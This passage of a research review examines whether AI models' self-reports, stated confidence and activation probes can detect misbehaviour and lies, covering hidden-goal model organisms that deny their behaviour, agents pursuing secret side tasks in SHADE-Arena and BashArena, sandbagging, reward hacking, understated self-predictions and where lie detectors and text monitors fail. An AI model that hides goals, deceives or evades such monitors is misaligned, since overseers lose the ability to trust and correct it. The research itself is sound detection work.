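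Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because a rate measured on 20 questions is noisy. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest achievable correlation, which they call the noise ceiling. They dropped combinations of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, the point at which noise accounts for half the variation in the measured rates. They also dropped combinations in which the behavior never occurred. For example, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the test conditions of one evaluation, so there were no differences to predict.

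Six of the twelve model entries are small and mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar chose the question wording using one part of the data and scored it once on the rest. The average correlations were as follows.

| What the model was shown | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
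|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

When given only a description, a model made predictions that were almost unrelated to its behaviour. Asking it which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour worked better, at +0.22, possibly because it never had to state an incriminating number. Showing the model its own measured rates under other conditions gave +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached +0.28 from the same records, so the useful information was in the records.

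Even the +0.24 correlation is modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in measured rates. The average measured behavior of the other models, which can be computed without asking the target model anything, correlated with the target's measured behavior at +0.53.

### What the generic question controls for

A correlation of +0.24 may not reflect even weak self-knowledge, because AI models tend to fail in similar situations, and a model that has read a lot about AI assistants can guess which ones. These guesses would correlate with the behavior of almost any model, including the one making them.

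The generic question measures how well such guesses alone predict a model's behavior. The test items and the answering model stay the same, and only the subject changes, from "you" to "capable AI agents in general". If a model had information about itself beyond this general picture, its answers about "you" should predict its behavior better than its generic answers do. They predicted it no better, with a difference of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any real advantage of asking about "you" is probably small.

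Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with that of other models. This comparison is more informative than the +0.35 in the table, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their noise, which alone could improve the prediction.

A failure to find self-knowledge means little if there is nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's reliable variation is its own:

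$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. For example, with $r_{\text{pool}} = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. Estimates of this share ranged from about 0.04 for exam knowledge, where models mostly do poorly on the same subjects, to about 0.97 for rule-breaking by agents. The table gives the correlations for each evaluation when the model saw the exact items.

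| Evaluation | Measured behavior | About itself | About AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Favoring applicants by demographic group | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning correct answers when a user objects | +0.37 | +0.43 |
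| Reward hacking | Choosing a well-paid answer the model believes is wrong | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| τ²-bench, policy | Changing airline bookings against the rules | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Passing a customer to a human agent | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| MASK | Asserting what the model does not believe, under pressure | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | +0.18 | +0.27 |

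The two airline evaluations give the strongest evidence for self-knowledge. They have some of the largest model-specific shares, and in both, the correlation was 0.20 higher for the question about "you" than for the generic one. But each model had only seven conditions, so the correlations are very noisy. Other models' answers about themselves also correlated with the target, at +0.24 and +0.21, which self-knowledge would not explain.

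After accounting for the average behavior of other models, answers based on the exact items still had a partial correlation of +0.12 with the target's behavior. This is another sign of a small specific signal, but it is weak evidence for self-knowledge because careful reading of the items could also produce it.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar problem with claims that models can report their hidden states. In earlier experiments, researchers labeled sentences according to a model's own activations, and the model learned to predict the labels from a few examples. Singh and colleagues showed that a classifier given only the input did equally well. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the task no longer revealed them, the models' accuracy fell closer to chance.

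### The flattering bias

Naming the model does change the rates it predicts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the prediction, so models were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had predicted in advance that models would understate their harmful behavior.

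On PropensityBench, models asked to predict their own behaviour from a description denied almost everything, and their predictions were on average 42 points too low. A lower threshold would easily correct a uniform understatement, but it can't correct blanket denial, because the answers don't rank the cases. A dataset that used such answers as labels would miss many of the positives, and a probe trained on it would learn to treat them as harmless.

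Larger models' self-reports were not clearly better. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement remains possible.

### Questionnaires

A model answering a personality questionnaire describes a general tendency instead of estimating a rate. Most of the questionnaires given to language models were written for people, so a poor match between a model's answers and its behavior could mean that the traits don't suit models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models are known to do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis grouped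 100 items into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three language-model judges rated all of them, and people rated 300 of them. Across models, the human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 on average. Self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

Guardedness is the most informative trait because it had the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Across models, the correlation between self-reported and human-rated guardedness was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with 25 models its interval also included zero. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

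The questionnaire's five traits reappeared in separate halves of the data, and models gave stable answers from one run to the next. So self-reports can be repeatable without being very informative about behavior.

Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. This was a single uncorrected test with a p-value of 0.04, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, a developer who checks self-reports only against a language model's labels could find good agreement even though the self-reports barely match people's ratings.

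### Asking changes the state

A developer might instead ask the model to rate its current state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every reply, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it could not affect later turns. They computed each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, a model that gave 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8 would have a rating of 7.1.

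The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's score on the reply itself. That score explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, even in the combinations of model and state where the relationship was clearly positive. The probe explained 13.6% when it was read at the token where the answer to the question begins.

The question had also changed what the probe measured, shifting the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the score just as much, so the mention of feelings was not the cause.

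The shift disrupted most of the conversations' order by score. It would have been harmless if it had moved every score by the same amount, because the order would have stayed the same. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between the score after the question and the score at the next ordinary reply was only 0.12.

When Martorell and Bianchi added a probe's direction to the activations, the corresponding rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings are not arbitrary. But a rating was usually associated at least as strongly with the probe for another state. The probe's score after the question may also partly reflect the digit the model is about to write.

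Emotional ratings in fairly small models are quite different from admissions of misconduct, but the result is still a reason for caution about any method that appends a question, because the activations it reads are not the ones that produced the reply. Such a method may work, but it needs to be tested separately against behavior.

### Stated confidence

A model's reported confidence is easier to check than its reported happiness, because its answers can be marked right or wrong. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. For the choice, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass earned nothing.

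If all three measured the same underlying confidence, they would rank the questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance, but the correlations were 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

The models' choices to answer or pass were sometimes inconsistent with their stated confidence. Under the scoring rule, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p - 2(1 - p)$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore answer, for an expected 0.7 points. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but they passed in 27% of those.

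Stated confidence can nevertheless appear well calibrated. On 842 questions where they could compare several signals, Ghosh and colleagues converted the verbal labels to probabilities and adjusted them on separate data. These probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 0.037. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a larger average gap, 0.070, but about twice the resolution, a measure of how well a signal separates correct from incorrect answers. A probe on the hidden states fell in between.

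The reason is that the adjusted confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. A model that gave 28% for every question would have no calibration gap, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These results come from one family of models with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent. A dataset of stated confidences should still include more than one wording, because this kind of instability cannot be detected with only one.

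### Training a model to report

Self-reports have been more accurate when researchers trained the model to give them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied versions of Qwen3-14B that had learned a hidden behavior through additional training. One switched to French when a rare marker appeared in the prompt. Another added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes.

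Their method, called SAR, requires the trained model and the dataset it was trained on.

1. The researchers run the model on prompts from that dataset and on ordinary prompts. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction for the behavior, as in Nguyen and colleagues' probe.
2. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the model answers questions such as whether there is anything unusual about its responses. None of these questions mentions the behavior.
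3. During this training, they penalize the adapter if the model's activations point too little along the behavior's direction. The penalty is $\max(0,\, 0.2 - \cos(h, v))$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $v$ the direction, so it disappears once the cosine reaches 0.2.
4. A separate penalty keeps the model describing the behavior in English. Without it, the French-switching model might simply answer in French.

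Kutsyk and Zieliński tested seven hidden behaviors and one control without any. They asked each model 100 questions and sampled five answers to each. On average, at least one of the five answers described the target behavior for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains a single adapter on many models with known behaviors and applies it to new ones. The earlier method's success also varied widely between models, from every question for one that inserted French phrases to none for one that switched to French.

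Counting the best of five answers is generous. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one would be right 67% of the time. An auditor also doesn't know which answer to believe. SAR's answers described a wrong behaviour 29% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier method. Independent raters also found fewer wrong behaviours with SAR, but a smaller improvement.

SAR uses the training data, so its reports might merely describe that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied SAR to the French-switching model at five stages of training, using the same dataset each time. SAR succeeded on at most 8% of questions while the marker had little effect on the model's language, and on more than half once the marker reliably triggered French. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned, though the test covered only one behaviour.

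Some reports also described behavior broader than the training examples. A model trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions had started giving false answers more widely, and a language-model judge counted 420 of 500 SAR reports as describing this broader tendency. That count is probably much too high, because independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports the judge called broad across the three behaviors tested this way.

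This success is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's negative results. They asked ordinary models how often the models would do something, while SAR trains a model to describe a direction that researchers have already found in its activations. SAR is therefore closer to a probe with text output. It is most useful for checking a model after additional training, because an auditor without the training data cannot compute the direction.

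Other training teaches a model to predict or judge its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their measured behaviour. The models became better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

Kutsyk and Zieliński compare their method with Split Personality Training, which comes closer to a trained admission. Split Personality Training adds an "honest persona" that reviews the model's reply and ends with a pass or fail. They report that it detected 96% of cases in a test Anthropic built for auditing models. The output is already a label, but training again determines when the model gives it, so developers would need to check it on kinds of misconduct that the training left out.

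### Appending a question and reading the response

A developer can also combine self-reports with classifiers by adding a question to the end of a conversation and using the model's answer probabilities or activations instead of its written answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues used the probabilities in an early version from 2023. Other researchers use the activations, and probes for lies can use a question such as "Did you lie?"

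Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o to classify a passage. They followed the passage with a "Yes" or "No" question, such as whether it contains violence. They either subtracted the score for "No" from the score for "Yes" or trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token. Because the question comes at the end, the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for many questions.

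Asking the question made probes more effective, especially when there were few labels. The plain "Yes" or "No" answer was a strong baseline that needed no labels, but probes could beat it with enough training data. Adding the "Yes" and "No" scores to the probe did not substantially improve on whichever worked better alone.

Probes had a particularly clear advantage at detecting false answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4o. How Tillman and Mossing built their dataset may explain part of this advantage. They sampled five answers per question and kept only questions where all five were correct or all five were wrong. Every answer to a question therefore had the same label, and a probe could score well by recognizing which questions GPT-4o tends to get wrong. They didn't use any question in both training and testing, so the probe could not have memorized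 the test questions.

Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model trained in a way that rewards deception could treat the appended question as a cue to answer deceptively. A probe that reads only the original conversation gives the model no such cue.

### Output confidence against probes

A model's output probabilities provide another measure of its confidence, which requires no labels and no question to the model. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, adjusted for answer length. They compared how well this score and linear probes identified wrong answers on 500 trivia questions across seven models.

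| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Output confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence beat the probe in every model with at least 410 million parameters. The largest difference in these figures is 0.101, although the paper's text gives it as 0.157.

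Roy and colleagues' result looks like the opposite of Tillman and Mossing's, but the two studies used different baselines. Tillman and Mossing used the model's verdict on an answer, while Roy and colleagues used the probabilities the model assigned as it wrote the answer. A model can spread its probability over several possible names when it writes an answer and still say "Yes" when asked whether that answer is correct.

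Tillman and Mossing also had more training data, with about 8,000 examples, while Roy and colleagues trained each probe on 400. Wu and Wei estimate that a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model can need more than a thousand labels to get halfway from chance to its floor. Their task and probe were different, but 400 labels may well have been too few. Output confidence is the sensible place to start for a developer with only a few hundred labels.

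Roy and colleagues consider timing the main advantage of probes, because a probe can flag a question before the model writes anything. Its AUROC at that point was a weak 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B. The first token's probabilities are also available by then, so they offer some measure of output confidence.

A probe that works before the model starts answering may be responding mainly to the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations from before generation to predict whether its sampled answers would disagree. They compared these probes with a classifier that saw only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the classifier did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. At its best layer, the probe did better in all 11 tests, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. Those differences are somewhat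 inflated, because Ghosh and colleagues picked the best of 21 layers on the same data.

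## Lie datasets, where the label depends on what the model believes

A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia has said something false, but it is lying only if it believes the capital is somewhere else. A dataset of lies therefore needs evidence of what the model believes, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers may lack this evidence even when they have trained the model to say something false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex, with no view either way. It is lying only in the first case, but its output is the same in all three.

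### Grounds for ascribing a belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization FAR.AI, label what they call knowing falsehoods. Suppose a model $M$ writes a response in a context $C$. The response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement $s$ for which

$$\mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

holds, meaning that the model believes $s$ to be false in that context. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and it leaves out statements that are true but misleading. It can even cover a true statement, if the model wrongly believes it to be false. The model's reasoning counts as part of the context, so a model that works out the truth in its reasoning and then denies it to the user has still stated a falsehood.

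Any one of three grounds is enough to ascribe a belief.

| Ground | What has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the context | The context clearly states the fact | A test log shows two failures, and the model reports none |
| Neutral elicitation | The model reliably states the fact once researchers remove a source of pressure and change as little else as possible | The model picks answer C ten times out of ten, then argues for D when told that the answer key says D |
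| Training | The model does well on training data that it could only fit by absorbing the fact | Researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden goal |

Each of these grounds for attributing a belief to a model can mislead. A small model may misread a long log. Pressure may change what a model believes as well as what it says; an answer key, for example, is evidence about the answer. Training is probably the weakest ground, because it is hard to rule out that the model learned a reflex instead of the fact.

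A falsehood is contextual if the context shows what the model believes, and introspective otherwise. The misreported test log is contextual, because anyone who reads the transcript can label it without knowing which model wrote it. A denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because its label depends on whether the model that wrote it has the goal. False statements about well-known facts, such as the capital of Australia, fall in between. Their label depends on what the model learned in training, but any competent model will have learned these facts.

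Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods because these don't require a separate check of each model's beliefs. They then test whether the probes also detect introspective falsehoods.

### Building FIBS

Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. Nineteen families, which contain 76% of the transcripts, consist of existing conversations with a follow-up question added, in the four versions mentioned earlier.

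| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Yes | 0 |
| Truthful | No | 1 |
| False | Yes | 1 |
| False | No | 0 |

Neither column predicts the label by itself. A probe that only recognizes false first answers has an AUROC of 0.5 on these rows, and so does one that only recognizes the word "No". To do better than that, a probe has to use a signal that depends on whether the reply fits the earlier answer.

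Another five families, with 18% of the rows, contain lies that various models wrote themselves. Models rarely lie without encouragement, so the researchers had them play deception games, instructed or pressured them to lie, or had them continue a long transcript in which the assistant had already behaved badly. If the lies had been the only on-policy rows, a probe could have learned to recognize the model's own writing, so the researchers added off-policy rows to the same families. The remaining 6% of rows cover special cases, such as an assistant that misrepresents the result of an earlier tool call.

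The two labels are equally common, no family has more than 8,000 rows, and the researchers controlled for length and number of messages. By comparing the labels with Claude Fable 5's verdicts, they estimate that 0.74% are wrong (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%), which is low for this field. When Cooney and colleagues had a model review an earlier dataset of wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones, and many of the questions seemed to have faulty answer keys. However, the comparison with Claude Fable 5 only tests whether another strong model interprets the transcripts the same way, not whether every monitored model understood the context well enough to know that the statement was false.

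FIBS is also fairly artificial. Only 5.5% of its rows include reasoning, and most of its settings are simple evaluations that don't look much like a deployed agent's work.

### More rows and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe, all using activations from six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The simplest is an ensemble that averages six linear probes, one per layer, each using a single token. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The other two, EFC and the axial probe, use every token in the final question and answer. EFC uses averages of the activations and how they vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation vector, the linear ensemble has about 25,000 weights and the axial probe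 about 7.3 million.

At test time, they usually append a question and score the transcript twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No". The difference between the two scores, called the contrast, removes any effect common to both.

Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the full training size of 152,980 rows. Going from 39,000 rows to the full set raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations of three models and four probes, and the interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of them. Most gains were small, ranging from 0.003 to 0.010 for Qwen3.5-397B. For Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the axial probe gained 0.026 and reached about 0.98, which roughly halved its gap to a perfect score of 1.

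The dataset was designed for variety, but using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005 when the total was held at 39,000 rows. Variety helped more at 6,000 rows, where using multiple families instead of one raised the simpler probes' AUROC by 0.016 to 0.049 in several comparisons. These results come from one model and one kind of test, so the extra families could still matter for other kinds of lie.

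### Agents with a hidden side task

SHADE-Arena's long agent tasks are quite different from most of the training data. In half the episodes, the agent has a secret assignment, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger's account. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues append the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compute the contrast.

With false alarms allowed on 1% of harmless steps, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged more of the steps after the side task began than Kimi K3 did when monitoring the agent's text. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points on both SHADE-Arena and BashArena, a similar benchmark of system administration tasks. The two approaches were closer by AUROC, with the best probe reaching 0.980 on BashArena and the best text monitor 0.976.

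This comparison gives the probes an advantage because the monitored model's context includes the instruction to pursue the side task. Its activations can reflect that instruction, which the text monitors do not see. A probe could therefore get part of its score just by detecting that a secret assignment exists.

The harmless steps make it possible to estimate how far this would go. For Qwen3.5-397B, 11,021 of them come from honest episodes and 5,875 from side-task episodes before the side task began. A probe that detected only the instruction would rank the harmful steps above the first group and tie with the second, for an AUROC of

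$$\frac{11{,}021 + 0.5 \times 5{,}875}{16{,}896} = 0.83$$

The best probes did much better, so they must also respond to something about the agent's progress or conduct. But these falsehoods are mostly contextual, and an agent that developed a hidden aim during training would have no such instruction in its context.

Larger probes seem most useful when the agent says little about what it is doing. On BashArena, Qwen3.5-397B used phrases such as "side task" or "penetration test" in 125 to 423 of the 628 episodes for each side task, while Kimi K3 used them in 8 to 24. On Kimi K3, the axial and EFC probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, and the two simpler probes scored 0.73 to 0.85.

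### Falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal

To test introspective falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then told the model that the answer key gave a different answer, and kept the cases where it switched without mentioning the key in its visible answer. Next they asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" "Yes" is false even if the answer key had sincerely persuaded the model. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe ranked the false replies above the true ones almost perfectly, but so did the model's self-report probabilities. A knowledgeable reader might also spot the false replies, since an answer that conflicts with what a strong model usually says is often wrong.

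A second test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. With the follow-up, every probe reached at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. However, 81% to 92% of each model's answers were too ambiguous to use, and the honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model. Differences between the questions may therefore explain part of the result.

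The hidden-goal test is the most relevant to auditing. It uses eight model organisms built on Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each has a hidden behavior and denies it when asked. Those denials are the lies, and the honest examples are the same organism's denials of the other organisms' behaviors. Most topics therefore appear as lies for one organism and as honest denials for others, so a probe that only responded to certain topics could not score high on every organism. The researchers removed the organism's reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and used the contrast. They trained separate probes on FIBS for each organism.

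| Hidden behavior | Axial probe AUROC | Linear ensemble AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by axial probe at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering requests toward animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Failing math questions in English | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 5% |
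| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Promoting a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

Probes trained on off-policy, contextual falsehoods clearly generalize to introspective ones. But the self-report has the same median AUROC as the axial probe (0.91) and needs no training data. A median recall of 40% at a 2% false positive rate is also too low to rule out a hidden goal.

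The Bird Labs organism gives the best evidence that a probe follows belief. It promotes the company only when its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. With free customers it behaves like the original model, so denying the promotion is a lie to enterprise customers but true for free ones. The probe caught 94% of the enterprise denials and flagged only 2% of the free ones. However, the free denials scored above unrelated honest answers with an AUROC of 0.75, so the topic or some trace of the goal also affected the score.

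The math organism is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has the hidden behavior when nobody has asked it any math. They tested this by first giving each organism a task from the relevant domain and leaving its visible answer in the conversation. For the math organism, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The rise fits their explanation, but adding the task also changes the kind of falsehood, because the conversation now contains a wrong answer that contradicts the denial. This is close to the contextual evidence the probe was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the example activated a belief or gave the probe a contradiction to detect.

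### Did-You-Lie probes on prompted and trained lies

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same organisms. They compared lies a model is prompted to tell with lies instilled by training.

For the prompted lies they built a dataset called Varied Deception.

1. They used Claude to remove trivia questions with wrong or ambiguous answers.
2. They kept only the questions that the tested model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer.
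3. The model then answered each question twice, once under one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once under one of 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction.
4. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

The dataset has about 5,000 examples per model. The researchers tuned the detectors on separate questions and prompts. Some of the role-play prompts may make a model temporarily adopt the false claim, so the researchers consider the dataset better for comparing detectors than for measuring their absolute performance.

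They tested four detectors on it. One is a chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer. Another is the Apollo probe (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which is applied to the answer itself. A third, the unrelated-questions classifier, applies Pacchiardi and colleagues' method to 50 follow-up questions unrelated to the answer.

The fourth detector, the Did-You-Lie probe, was new. To train it, the researchers asked a model which country a famous city is in and told it to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. They then asked "Did you lie in the last message?" and trained the probe on the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". They discarded honest answers followed by a false confession, so every "yes" came from a model that had lied. A "no" could come from a model that had answered honestly or one that was sticking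 to its lie, and the probe had to use the activations to tell the two apart.

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The trend is encouraging, but it covers only prompted lies.

For the trained lies, Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms by training Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B on seven hidden behaviors. They left out one pairing of model and behavior because it did not lie consistently. For each behavior, they wrote a system prompt describing it, recorded transcripts of the model acting under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and then trained the model on the transcripts without the prompt. The organisms reason openly about their hidden behavior but deny it in their answers.

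| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones, where 0.50 is chance. Part of the fall came from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary instruction-following answers. The Apollo probe's scores on trained lies mostly stayed below its threshold, although it still tended to score lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the AUROC fell too, so better thresholds would not have restored the earlier performance.

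Cooney and colleagues also gave an untrained model the system prompt for the secret about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its later drop in accuracy probably came from the fine-tuning. The other two trained detectors were near chance, and they seem unable to detect lies about this kind of secret, whether it comes from a prompt or from training.

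They conclude that current detectors cannot support claims such as "this model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a hidden goal". They think detectors could more plausibly add weaker evidence to a larger audit.

### Verifying a belief takes a lie detector

To label a model's denial as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. A benchmark can therefore include only lies that some method has already detected, and it may miss the ones that matter most.

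Cooney and colleagues accept this circularity. They use the chain of thought to expose the hidden belief, and keep a denial as an example of lying only if the belief appears there. This clearly favors the chain-of-thought judge, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. The effect on probes is less certain. A belief that appears in the chain of thought may also be easier to find in the model's activations, which would make the probes look better than they would on a belief the model leaves out of its reasoning.

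The reasoning may also imitate the training transcripts, which contained reasoning of the same kind. Cooney and colleagues therefore looked for the belief in tasks unlike the training data. In one task, they asked the organism that believes its user is a woman to translate a sentence about visiting a bakery into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. It reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form. Over many such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for Qwen3.5 and 78% for Qwen3.6. Even a perfectly consistent organism would score below 100%, since some tasks allow a neutral answer. On 94% of unfamiliar math questions, the math organisms reasoned about underperforming.

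This is better evidence than exists for most earlier organisms. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open organisms and found that several had no check on belief, and that others could have learned a conditioned response. Asking the organism is not a reliable check either, because many of these organisms are based on Llama-3.3-70B, which falsely confessed to four hidden behaviors on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions before any organism training. The two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

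Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it did not flag. Their high scores therefore apply to fairly clear cases. Neither study shows how probes perform on beliefs the model never puts into words.

### Why the two studies disagree about hidden goals

The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the headline figures, because Cooney and colleagues emphasize balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold and Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasize AUROC. A gap remains even by AUROC, where the Did-You-Lie probe has a median of 0.75 on the organisms and the axial probe has 0.94 on the seven that the studies share, but the researchers changed many things at once.

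| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe trained on FIBS |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own answers about famous cities | About 153,000 mostly off-policy transcripts |
| Activations | One layer at one token | Six layers at every token of the last question and answer |
| What it scores | The answer to "Did you lie?" | The denial itself, with the preceding reasoning left in |
| Honest examples | Answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of other organisms' hidden behaviors |
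| Organisms | Built on Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | Built on Qwen3.6 only |

The preceding reasoning does not explain most of the gap, even though it states the hidden goal and the probe may be picking up that text. With the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, the axial probe's median on the seven shared organisms is still 0.90, judging by the per-organism scores above.

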